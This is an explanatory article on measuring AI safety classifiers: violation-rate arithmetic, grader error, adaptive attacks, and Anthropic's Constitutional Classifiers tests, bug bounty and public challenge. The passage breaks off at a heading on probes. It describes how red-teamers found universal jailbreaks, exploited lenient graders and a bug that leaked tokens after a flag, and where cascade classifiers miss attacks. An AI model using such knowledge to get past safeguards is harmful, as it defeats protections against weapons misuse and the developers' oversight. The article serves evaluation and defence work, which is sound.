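# How improvements in AI safety classifiers are measured, and whether they hold against adaptive attacks

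## What a safety classifier does and how a reduction in violations is calculated

A safety classifier is a program that checks the requests people send to a large language model, the model's answers, or both, and blocks whatever breaks a written policy. The policy might forbid help with making chemical weapons or breaking into computer networks. Many classifiers are themselves language models, called guard models, and are usually smaller than the model they protect. Others are small components that read the protected model's internal activity. Developers add classifiers because training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves gaps, and people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should block.

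When a developer releases a new classifier, the headline result is usually a fall in the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a drop from 86% to 4.4% in its announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Such a figure depends on which attacks the testers chose, who decided whether an attack had succeeded, how many tries each attack got, how many harmless requests the classifier blocked, and which system served as the baseline for comparison. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

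### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier checks the request before the model answers. It can stop a harmful exchange early, but it has to predict what the answer would contain. An output classifier checks the answer, where any harmful content will appear, though an answer can look harmless without the request. An exchange classifier checks both together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues adopted this design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) after testers got past an older system that judged requests and answers separately.

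Chat products show an answer while the model is still writing it, so an output classifier has to score the answer before it is complete. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained theirs to give a score after every token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. The score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the score passes a set level. The user can still read the text that appeared before the cutoff, so testers must decide how to count partial answers. In one of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as defeated if the classifier flagged the answer at any point, and they acknowledged that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

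A flag does not always lead to a block. Some systems run a classifier that needs little compute on every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more, which makes the final decision. Other systems let the answer through and flag the conversation for later review. The flagging rate of such a system measures how much its operators could notice, and it may overstate how many harmful answers they prevented.

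### From a score to a block

Most classifiers give each item x a score s(x), and the operator chooses a threshold τ. The system blocks x whenever s(x) > τ. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier fails to flag, and the detection rate is one minus the miss rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. Neither error rate gives the share of blocks that were correct, because one counts only harmful items and the other only harmless ones. When harmful requests are rare, most blocked requests can be harmless.

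Operators commonly set the threshold using harmless prompts. In the procedure that Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond AUROC*, the operator chooses a tolerable false-positive rate α, scores a set of harmless prompts, and places the threshold τ at the score that only a fraction α of them exceed. With 200 harmless prompts and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold goes just below the ten highest scores. Sharma and colleagues had to set thresholds for two classifiers at once, so they tried many pairs and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying under fixed limits on false positives.

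The violation rate is the share of test attempts that get a harmful answer from the whole system, meaning the model and classifier together. For attack prompts, researchers usually call it the attack success rate. It differs from the miss rate because an attack has to get past the model's own training as well as the classifier. If a classifier misses 200 of 1,000 attack prompts and the model itself refuses 120 of those 200, the miss rate is 20% and the violation rate is 8%. Reports that give only one of these figures are easy to misread. Tehabsim and colleagues warn that their detection rates measure attack prompts caught, not harm prevented.

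### Absolute and relative reduction

Write V₀ for the violation rate of the baseline and V₁ for the rate with the new classifier. There are two standard ways to express the improvement:

Absolute reduction = V₀ − V₁

Relative reduction = 1 − V₁/V₀

The absolute reduction is the fall in the violation rate, in percentage points, and the relative reduction is that fall as a share of the baseline rate. The two figures can differ greatly. Suppose testers send 1,000 attack prompts to a model with no classifier, and 800 produce a harmful answer. When they send the same prompts to the model with version 1 of a classifier, 80 produce a harmful answer. With version 2, 20 do.

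| Comparison | Violation rates | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 against no classifier | 80% to 8% | 72 points | 90% |
| Version 2 against no classifier | 80% to 2% | 78 points | 97.5% |
| Version 2 against version 1 | 8% to 2% | 6 points | 75% |

A developer could truthfully announce version 2 as a 97.5% improvement, a 75% improvement or a 6-percentage-point improvement. Version 1 had already removed 90% of the violations and accounts for most of the 97.5%, so the other two figures better show what version 2 added. The 6 points are the number of additional harmful answers avoided per hundred attacks of this sort. The 75% better reflects how much harder an attack becomes. If every try had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need 12.5 tries on average to get one harmful answer past version 1, and 50 to get one past version 2.

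The relative reduction also depends on the baseline. If the unguarded model had refused most of these prompts, so that only 200 of the 1,000 succeeded, version 2's 20 violations would be a 90% reduction instead of 97.5%, even though its users would be just as safe. When the prompts and the underlying model stay the same, the relative reduction against no classifier is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the classifier stopped. This no longer holds if the developer changes the model, the prompts or the definition of success between the two measurements.

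### Why the false-positive rate has to match

An operator can reduce violations without improving the classifier by lowering the threshold for blocking a request. In the invented example, suppose version 1 blocks 0.1% of harmless requests at the setting that lets 80 attacks through. If its operator lowers the threshold until it blocks 1% of harmless requests, perhaps only 20 attacks get through. That is the same 75% reduction that version 2 achieved, but version 1 now wrongly refuses ten times as many harmless requests as before.

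A small change in a classifier's threshold can greatly change its detection rate. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors that read a model's internal activity. For one detector and one type of attack, a threshold change that raised the detection rate from 11.4% to 100% raised the false-positive rate only from 5.4% to 7.6%. They measured false positives on 500 prompts from real users, so the change flagged only eleven more harmless prompts. This is an extreme case, since the 500 attack prompts were all variants of a single request, but it shows that a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate.

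Two versions of a classifier should therefore be compared at the same false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues did this in several of their experiments by setting each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also reports the false-positive rate alongside its result. Its method, in which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 assesses its own conversations, flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, at a 1% false-positive rate. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, so it would not reveal harm that both missed.

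False-positive rates must also be measured on the same kind of harmless traffic to be comparable. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's thresholds to allow 5% false positives on a curated set of instructions. On prompts from real users, the same thresholds gave false-positive rates between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four language models the detector was applied to. A developer who calibrates on easy harmless prompts will report a better trade-off between detection and false positives than users get.

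Some papers report the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, instead of choosing a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would accept. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, one detector had an average AUROC of 0.962 across twelve types of attack, but it caught 17.4% of the attacks when false positives were held to about 1%.

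### Who decides what counts as a violation

The grader is the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a violation. Human graders are slow and expensive, so most large tests use a language model. Sharma and colleagues gave their model a list of points that a full harmful answer would contain, drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. In their tests with human attackers, an answer counted as a violation if it earned at least half the score of an unrestricted answer. In their automated tests, it had to cover a quarter of the topics, including at least two distinct harmful ones. Changing these thresholds changes the measured violation rate, even if the classifier stays the same.

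Graders also make mistakes, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what the mistakes do. Let α now stand for the true violation rate, let t be the share of harmful answers that the grader recognises, and let f be the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. The rate that testers can expect to measure is

tα + f(1 − α)

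Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true rate of harmful answers, 50%, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on both. If the grader recognises 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly marks 16% of its harmless ones as harmful, the measured rate is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% for the second system, its measured rate is 60%, which is 14 points higher even though the two systems are equally safe.

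At low violation rates, the term f(1 − α) dominates the measured violation rate. If the testers of versions 1 and 2 use a fairly good grader, which recognises 90% of harmful answers and wrongly marks 2% of harmless ones, they will measure the true rates of 8% and 2% as about 9.0% and 3.8%. The relative reduction then shrinks from 75% to 58%. Even with a perfect classifier, they would still measure a violation rate of 2%.

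Real graders can do much worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several widely used automated graders with 6,642 human labels and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard because it included only answers that another automated grader had already marked as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that graders get right. But disputed answers like these determine whether a violation rate comes out at 2% or 4%. The paper also found that much of the reported success of some attacks came from the grader's false alarms, especially when an attack generated thousands of answers and so gave the grader many chances to err.

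### Chance, and the attacker who tries again

Part of any measured difference is due to chance. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for version 2's 2% violation rate runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%, and the 75% improvement on version 1 could plausibly be between 60% and 85%. With 100 prompts, 8 violations for version 1 and 2 for version 2 would give the same 75% improvement, but its interval would run from a 95% improvement to a slight deterioration.

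Testers can learn more from the same data by comparing two classifiers' results on each prompt. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, used McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. If b is the number that only the first gets right and c is the number that only the second gets right, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above about 3.8 is unlikely to be due to chance. For example, if version 2 stops 65 attacks that version 1 let through, but lets through 5 that version 1 stopped, the statistic is (5 − 65)²/(5 + 65), or about 51.

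The true violation rate can be above zero even when no try in a test succeeds. If the true rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper 95% bound on the rate. This bound is about 3% after 100 tries with no successes and 0.3% after 1,000. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns that detecting no events does not show that a drug is free of the risk.

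An attacker, unlike a test prompt, can come back. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

An attacker with a 2% chance of success per try has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries and about an 87% chance in 100. At version 1's rate of 8%, those chances are 57% and more than 99.9%. So the 75% reduction helps a good deal against someone who gives up after 10 tries, but much less against someone who makes 100. A classifier that lets nothing through in 1,000 test tries could still have a true violation rate of 0.3%, and at that rate an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

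Published comparisons sometimes mix success rates per attempt with success rates per question after many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that had rated one attack method at 89% and another at 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 tries at each harmful question and counted as successful if the most harmful-looking answer passed the grader. The other method had one try. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the gap between the scores is little help in judging which method was better. Comparisons of classifiers have the same problem when one developer reports violations per attempt and another reports them per question after many attempts.

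Both formulas assume that tries are independent, which is seldom true in tests. A thousand prompts made from ten templates may hold little more information than ten prompts, in which case the bound of 3/n is far too low. Repeated tries can also succeed less often than the formula predicts. Version 2's rate of 2% could mean that every prompt has a 2% chance of working, or that 20 particular prompts always work and the other 980 never do. In the second case, an attacker gains nothing by repeating one of the 980, but one who finds any of the 20 has a method that works every time.

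### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks written before the classifier is measured. It is easy to run and repeat, and it lets a developer compare two versions on identical prompts. Its result is an average over the set, so it depends heavily on which prompts are chosen. Young ran ten public guard models on prompts from published collections and on 145 newly written ones. The model with the best overall score handled 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that some of the published prompts were in training data, though the new prompts may also have been harder. A test set can also make a classifier look worse than it is by including questions that are acceptable to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden questions about politics from one well-known test and judged that answering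 would clearly break the developer's policy in only one case.

An average violation rate can understate the risk from attackers who know which type of attack works best. If a test has twelve equally common types of attack, and a classifier always stops eleven but never stops the twelfth, its violation rate is 8.3%, almost the same as version 1's. Yet anyone who knows about the twelfth type can succeed every time. Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar weakness in their tests. On one language model, a detector caught an average of 74.2% of attacks across twelve types, but only 0.2% of the attacks of one type.

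Averages also hide universal jailbreaks, which are single jailbreaks that work with little change on most or all of a set of forbidden questions. Suppose ten jailbreaks are each tried on ten questions, for a total of 100 attempts. The violation rate is 10% if each jailbreak works on one question, but it is also 10% if one jailbreak works on all ten questions and the other nine never work. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need reliable answers at nearly every step to carry out a long technical process.

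Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) considers a system that fails once in a billion times and calculates that a million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Someone deliberately searching for it might find it quickly. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) starts from the same concern, that a standard robustness score gives no information about the cases that are easiest to attack.

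In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack to get past a particular classifier. Each failed attempt gives the attacker some information about where the classifier draws the line between what it blocks and what it allows. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes the resulting imbalance, in which the attacker keeps learning about the defence while the defence stays fixed. The researchers ran two adaptive attack programs against two existing defences, and both defences failed.

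The broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Two of the defences had let through as few as 1% of the ready-made attacks in a standard test, but let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so a lenient grader does not explain the result. Many of the twelve defences relied on special instructions or extra training for the model rather than a separate classifier, so the 90% figure can't be assumed to hold for a commercial classifier. The study is still relevant to classifiers because near-zero success rates on static tests failed to predict the rates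 under adaptive attack.

### What the attacker can see and spend

How well an attacker can adapt depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the complete model, can watch its internal states, and can calculate how a small change in the input would alter any score. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access into a setting where the attacker sees the model's numerical scores and a stricter one where the attacker sees only the final text or decision. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds grey-box access, where the attacker has partial knowledge, and no-box access, where the attacker cannot query the system at all.

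A person typing into a commercial chatbot has strict black-box access and learns from each attempt only whether the chatbot answered or refused. But if the product uses a guard model that anyone can download, an attacker can develop attacks with full white-box access to that model and then try them on the product, even if the product's language model is secret.

White-box tests stand in for the worst case, because an attacker who knows everything about a system should do at least as well as one who knows less. If a strong white-box attack fails, this suggests that weaker attackers would fail too, but does not prove it. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a failed attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because the search may have missed an attack that works.

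The attack budget, meaning the queries, hours or money that an attacker may use, matters as much as access. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plentiful computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all, so their results do not show how large a budget an attacker would need. For a company running a classifier, the size of that budget is often what matters, since the company can close the accounts of people who keep triggering the classifier. Companies explore this through red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. Human red-teamers do not work through a fixed list of prompts, so there is no natural set of attempts over which to calculate a violation rate. Cunningham and colleagues instead divided the number of serious weaknesses found by the number of queries the red-teamers sent, and reported how many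 hours the discoveries took.

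## Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, 2025

Anthropic tested one version of its first Constitutional Classifiers with a fixed set of attack prompts and an earlier prototype with human red-teamers. Sharma and colleagues reported both results in one paper. On the fixed prompts, the classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The red-teamers spent 3,000 hours attacking the prototype and found no universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests for Anthropic to sell it. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public challenge in which anyone could attack the system.

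| Test | Classifiers built from | Forbidden subject | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming of the prototype | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% in total | 183 active people |
| Automated test | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 10,000 synthetic prompts |
| Public challenge | Not given | Chemical weapons | Not given | 339 people who passed at least one question |

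### From written rules to training data

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English that define which kinds of content to block and which to allow. The chemical weapons version lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. Sharma and colleagues gave these rules to a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request. It wrote requests in each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another language model removed the cases where the first had refused. The researchers expanded the remaining data by translating it, paraphrasing it and rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks, and they added a pool of harmless requests from contractors. To cover a new danger, they can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real misuse.

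Including the list of harmless topics in training improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. This helped because the researchers set the classifiers' thresholds using harmless prompts. If a classifier gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions, they have to raise its threshold, and more attacks then score below it.

The input classifier is a language model trained to complete a sentence stating whether a conversation is harmful. The output classifier has to judge unfinished answers, so it learns from every partial version of each answer. For an answer of T tokens, with a label y of 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not, training minimises

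λ·L(next token) + Σₖ L(y, pₖ), summed over k = 1 to T

Here pₖ is the classifier's estimate, after k tokens, that the complete answer will be harmful. The loss L(y, pₖ) is binary cross-entropy, −[y log pₖ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₖ)], which grows quickly when the classifier is confident and wrong. The next-token term, weighted by λ, maintains the classifier's ability to predict ordinary text. At the start of training, pₖ was the score at token k alone. Over the first three-quarters of training, the researchers gradually replaced it with the highest score up to token k, because the system can't reverse its decision once it has cut off an answer.

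### The fall from 86% to 4.4%

For the automated test, the researchers trained both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used them to guard the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic says the test used 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Claude gave harmful answers to 86% of them without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

Anthropic's researchers built the prompts from ten forbidden questions about chemical weapons. They combined elements of published jailbreaks, attacks from internal red-teaming of prototypes, and automatic text rewriting. They then discarded every prompt that did not get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. This filter removes attacks too garbled for any model to answer. It also helps explain the high baseline of 86%, which is the success rate of attacks selected for their strength, not of jailbreaks in general.

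It is less clear how many of the attacks were new to the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attempts that used no element from the training data, some of them designed to beat classifiers, and say the result is for held-out attempts. Anthropic's announcement reports the same result for all 10,000 prompts. If the announcement is right, more than 4,000 of the prompts may have used kinds of rewriting that also appeared in the training data.

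The researchers also used this dataset to tune the two blocking thresholds. Adjusting two numbers can't fit thousands of prompts closely, so the gain was probably small. A bigger limitation is that all the prompts concern the same ten questions, so they test many disguises but only a narrow range of requests.

The grader counted an answer as a violation if it covered about a quarter of the points in a typical helpful-only answer, such as two out of eight. Many fragmentary answers meet this low threshold, which tends to make the classifiers look worse. Before grading, a model turned any disguised answer back into plain English, and a final check confirmed that the answer addressed the original question.

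Most of this grading used complete answers, although a user would see only the text before the cutoff. In a separate check on 10,000 answers, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases the text before the cutoff was already harmful. It is unclear whether the 4.4% includes such cases.

### Two figures that round to 95%

Anthropic's announcement says that the guarded system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts. This figure is 100% minus 4.4%, or 95.6%, and it includes attempts that Claude would have refused without a classifier. A year later, Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* described the same result as blocking 95% of the attacks that might otherwise have got past Claude's training. This second figure is the relative reduction in successful jailbreaks, 1 − 4.4/86, or 94.9%.

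Out of 10,000 attempts, Claude alone would stop 1,400 and let 8,600 succeed. With the classifiers, the system would stop 9,560 and let 440 succeed. The system therefore stops 95.6% of attempts, and the classifiers reduce successes by 94.9%. These percentages are close only because Claude alone stopped so few attempts. If it had let through 20%, a final success rate of 4.4% would still mean that the system stopped 95.6% of attempts, but the relative reduction in successes would be 78%.

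### What the classifiers cost

On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals, too few to distinguish from chance. Cunningham and colleagues later quoted this increase as the system's refusal rate, but it excludes the refusals Claude makes without the classifiers.

The classifiers block harmless chemistry questions much more often than average. Among 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude refused 3.6% on its own and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, but only 1.5% of those in MMLU, a broader and easier exam. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so they attribute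 the problem to the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry.

The classifiers raised the cost of computation by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues estimated this figure from Anthropic's prices and the average length of 1,000 real exchanges. They also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a classifier by giving it written instructions, with no special training. All three versions let through more attacks, refused more harmless conversations and cost more to run than the trained classifiers.

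### Human attackers against the prototype

The human test ran for two months through HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people from about 800 applicants, and 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Participants were offered up to $15,000 to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. They could only query the system, but they knew its general design. For most of the programme, they could also resubmit each report once after learning which of their answers had passed.

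The figure of "over 3,000 hours" is a cautious one, drawn from an uncertain estimate. Nobody timed the attackers, so the researchers estimated their hours from usage logs, calibrated against the hours that 69 participants reported. Their central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants may have overstated their hours, which would inflate the whole range.

Sharma and colleagues scored the reports at two levels. Under the loose criterion, an answer needed at least half the score of a helpful-only model's answer. Nine reports passed on more than six questions, but none passed on all ten. Under the strict criterion, an answer had to be about as detailed as the helpful-only model's, and no report passed on more than five questions. Even when the researchers pooled each person's submissions, the best attacker passed on only six.

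The questions also varied a lot in difficulty. At the loose level, four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest, so a different choice of ten questions could have changed the outcome. Many of the best-scoring reports had exploited the grader with long or vaguely relevant answers that happened to mention enough of the listed points. A software error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, and because of it one report seemed to answer all ten questions. The researchers didn't count that report against the classifier, although a real attacker would have benefited from the error.

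They argued that partial success is worth little to someone following a long technical process. In their illustrative model, each step succeeds 95% of the time with fully detailed help and 50% of the time with half the detail. An attacker who gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest has an average success rate of

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77 per step

Over 50 steps, the chance of completing the process falls from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰). This assumes that every step needs the model's help and that a failed step can't be repeated. The researchers acknowledge that real people could often recover by asking again. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the contest counted only universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. His objection is strongest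 when an attacker needs help with just one or two steps.

The human attackers worked only on the prototype, which refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A threshold that low makes a classifier much harder to beat, so the result doesn't apply to the version that scored 4.4%. The researchers rebuilt the prototype with the improved training method and replayed a sample of the human attacks on it. Fewer succeeded, and the false-positive rate was about 1.7%. But the attackers had written those prompts to beat the original prototype, so this was a static test of the rebuilt version.

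The baseline also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Claude without classifiers gave harmful answers to about 14% of the human-written prompts in the replayed sample, compared with 86% of the synthetic ones. The prototype's classifiers cut the 14% to 0.5%. The relative reduction of 96% is close to the headline figure, but the absolute reduction is only 13.5 percentage points, compared with 81.6 on the synthetic prompts. Even a helpful-only model gave harmful answers to only 16% of the human-written prompts, probably because people had changed the meaning of their questions while trying to get past the classifiers.

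### The public challenge of February 2025

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week. It had eight levels, each a question related to chemical weapons, which participants had to pass in order. 13,960 people tried the demonstration and spent more than 10,000 hours on it. Anthropic counted as participants only the 339 who passed the first question, and they held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours.

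Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline case, which needed considerable changes for some questions and parts of the answer to the last one. The other two used several different jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

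Claude graded each answer by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards. It refused to grade about 1% of the time overall and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic later estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all gradings, too few to cast doubt on the four winners.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds that the four winning entries each took at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. These figures exclude the time spent by everyone who failed. Dividing the 3,700 hours by four gives about 925 hours per winning entry. An attacker who expects to succeed after 50 hours is therefore probably too optimistic, although a skilled one might need far fewer than 925.

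The passing answers were also less complete than those of a helpful-only model. Their average scores, summed over the eight questions, were 69% of the helpful-only total. Much of this gap is probably because participants moved on as soon as they had passed. On the second question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the helpful-only ones.

The 4.4% is an average over a particular set of prompts, so these results don't contradict it. The challenge produced no comparable violation rate, because its 300,000 chats include harmless experiments and repeated attempts. Anthropic also didn't say whether the challenge used exactly the same classifiers as the automated test, though both sets guarded against the same kind of weapon. The challenge does undercut a second finding from the automated test, that no single way of rewriting the prompts got answers to all ten questions. Sharma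 and colleagues had taken this as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks, but people who could adapt to the system found one within a week. Later testing of this generation of classifiers found more universal jailbreaks, and experts also found some in an early version of its successor.

The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned from the grader whether each answer was good enough, while a real attacker without expertise would have to try the instructions out. On the sixth question, the successful participants went through at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so a jailbreak that worked once kept working. But the challenge lasted only seven days, while a determined group could spend months on a real attack.

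### Testing the classifiers before release

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic's internal policy requires these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL3 protections* says Anthropic had not established whether Claude Opus 4 was that capable and adopted the protections as a precaution. The protections were meant to stop universal jailbreaks and extended help with these weapons, not to block every isolated dangerous fact.

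Anthropic tested candidate classifiers for the release on 10,000 new attack prompts made from 25 biology questions, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. The remaining 0.3% is not comparable with the earlier 4.4% attack success rate, because the subject, the questions and the attacks had all changed. The 99.7% is also a detection rate, and Anthropic gave no success rate for the same prompts without classifiers.

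The fairer comparison used successful attacks from the earlier bug bounty. The old system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, blocked 93.1% of them, and the new one blocked 98.3%. The miss rate fell from 6.9% to 1.7%, a 75% reduction. But people had devised these attacks against an early version of the old system, so some of the improvement may be due to nobody having tried to beat the new one yet. Anthropic also didn't report false-positive rates alongside the two block rates.

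Anthropic warned that the February results might not carry over to the new classifiers, which were smaller and had to meet a lower target for false positives. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited people to attack an updated version before its release. That program and other red-teaming found several jailbreaks, most of which produced poor answers.

Anthropic then tested whether one of these jailbreaks would help a novice. It divided 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology into three groups and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. Those with a helpful-only model did much better than those with only the internet. Those with a guarded model and an expert's jailbreak did no better than the internet group, despite having an extra day. With only eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit,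 and Anthropic cautioned that other jailbreaks might impair a model's abilities less.

None of these measurements covers traffic that the classifiers don't screen. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the biological weapons classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

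### Patching jailbreaks after discovery

Anthropic expected people to find new jailbreaks, so its case for ASL-3 also depended on fixing them quickly. The method comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). A language model writes many variations of one observed jailbreak for other harmful requests, and the developer retrains the classifier on them.

Peng and colleagues tried this on six types of attack, with 1,000 generated variations for each. After the classifier had learned from a single example of each type, further attacks of the same types succeeded 99.6% less often. Altered versions, meant to imitate an attacker adjusting to the retraining, succeeded 93.6% less often. The researchers set the threshold to keep the original refusal rate, so the gain did not come simply from blocking more requests. But they had chosen the alterations in advance, and no attacker searched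 for a way around the retrained classifier.

Anthropic repeated the experiment with about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming, split by date. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate on the later half by 95%, from 11% to 0.53%. Again, the people who wrote the later attacks had never faced the patched classifier. False positives on GPQA's biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, so some of the gain may have come from blocking more biology in general. Anthropic thought adding harmless biology examples to the training data could correct this.

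Retraining took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, but deploying the new classifier could take days. Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This forecast depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how fast the company can fix them. If each fix takes one day, a new jailbreak could appear every five to ten days and the forecast would still hold. If each takes ten days, the longest time Anthropic gave for its ordinary fixes, one could appear only every 50 to 100 days.

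Anthropic can start fixing a jailbreak only after learning of it. To find out sooner, the company paid up to $26,000 for reports, ran slower and more powerful classifiers over past conversations, and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets. Anthropic thought it unlikely that someone would find a highly effective jailbreak long before anyone else did and keep it secret. The retraining experiments did not test that judgement, because they began with jailbreaks the researchers already had.

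## Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026

In Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues presented in January 2026, Anthropic changed the basic design of its classifiers rather than just retraining them on new jailbreaks. Renewed testing had found weaknesses in the previous generation. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic credits part of that testing to teams from the US and British governments.

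The paper compares four systems: a version of the previous generation and three newer designs. The last of these, the production system, guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's headline claims for it are a 40-fold reduction in compute, an 87% reduction in refusals, and only one serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts. Both reductions are smaller when measured against the previous generation, and one serious weakness is too few to rank the four systems.

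### Judging the whole exchange

The first change was to replace the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It uses the conversation to interpret many answers that would be ambiguous by themselves, but it needs 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced.

Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computing required by using a two-stage cascade, in which a small classifier escalates suspicious exchanges to a larger one. They trained the larger one from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller one from an internal model about a third of its size. Frequent false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable, because each one only adds some computing and the user never notices.

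Missed attacks are a different matter, since the larger classifier never sees what the smaller one lets pass. If the first stage fails to escalate a share m₁ of harmful exchanges, and the second stage clears a share m₂ of those it receives, the miss rate of the cascade is

m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂

If the first stage misses 2% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 3% of the rest, the cascade misses 4.9%. Even a perfect second stage could not bring that below 2%. An operator therefore sets the first threshold low and accepts more escalations. In the production system, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system refused 0.05%, so the second stage released roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges that reached it.

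### Probes on the model's internal activity

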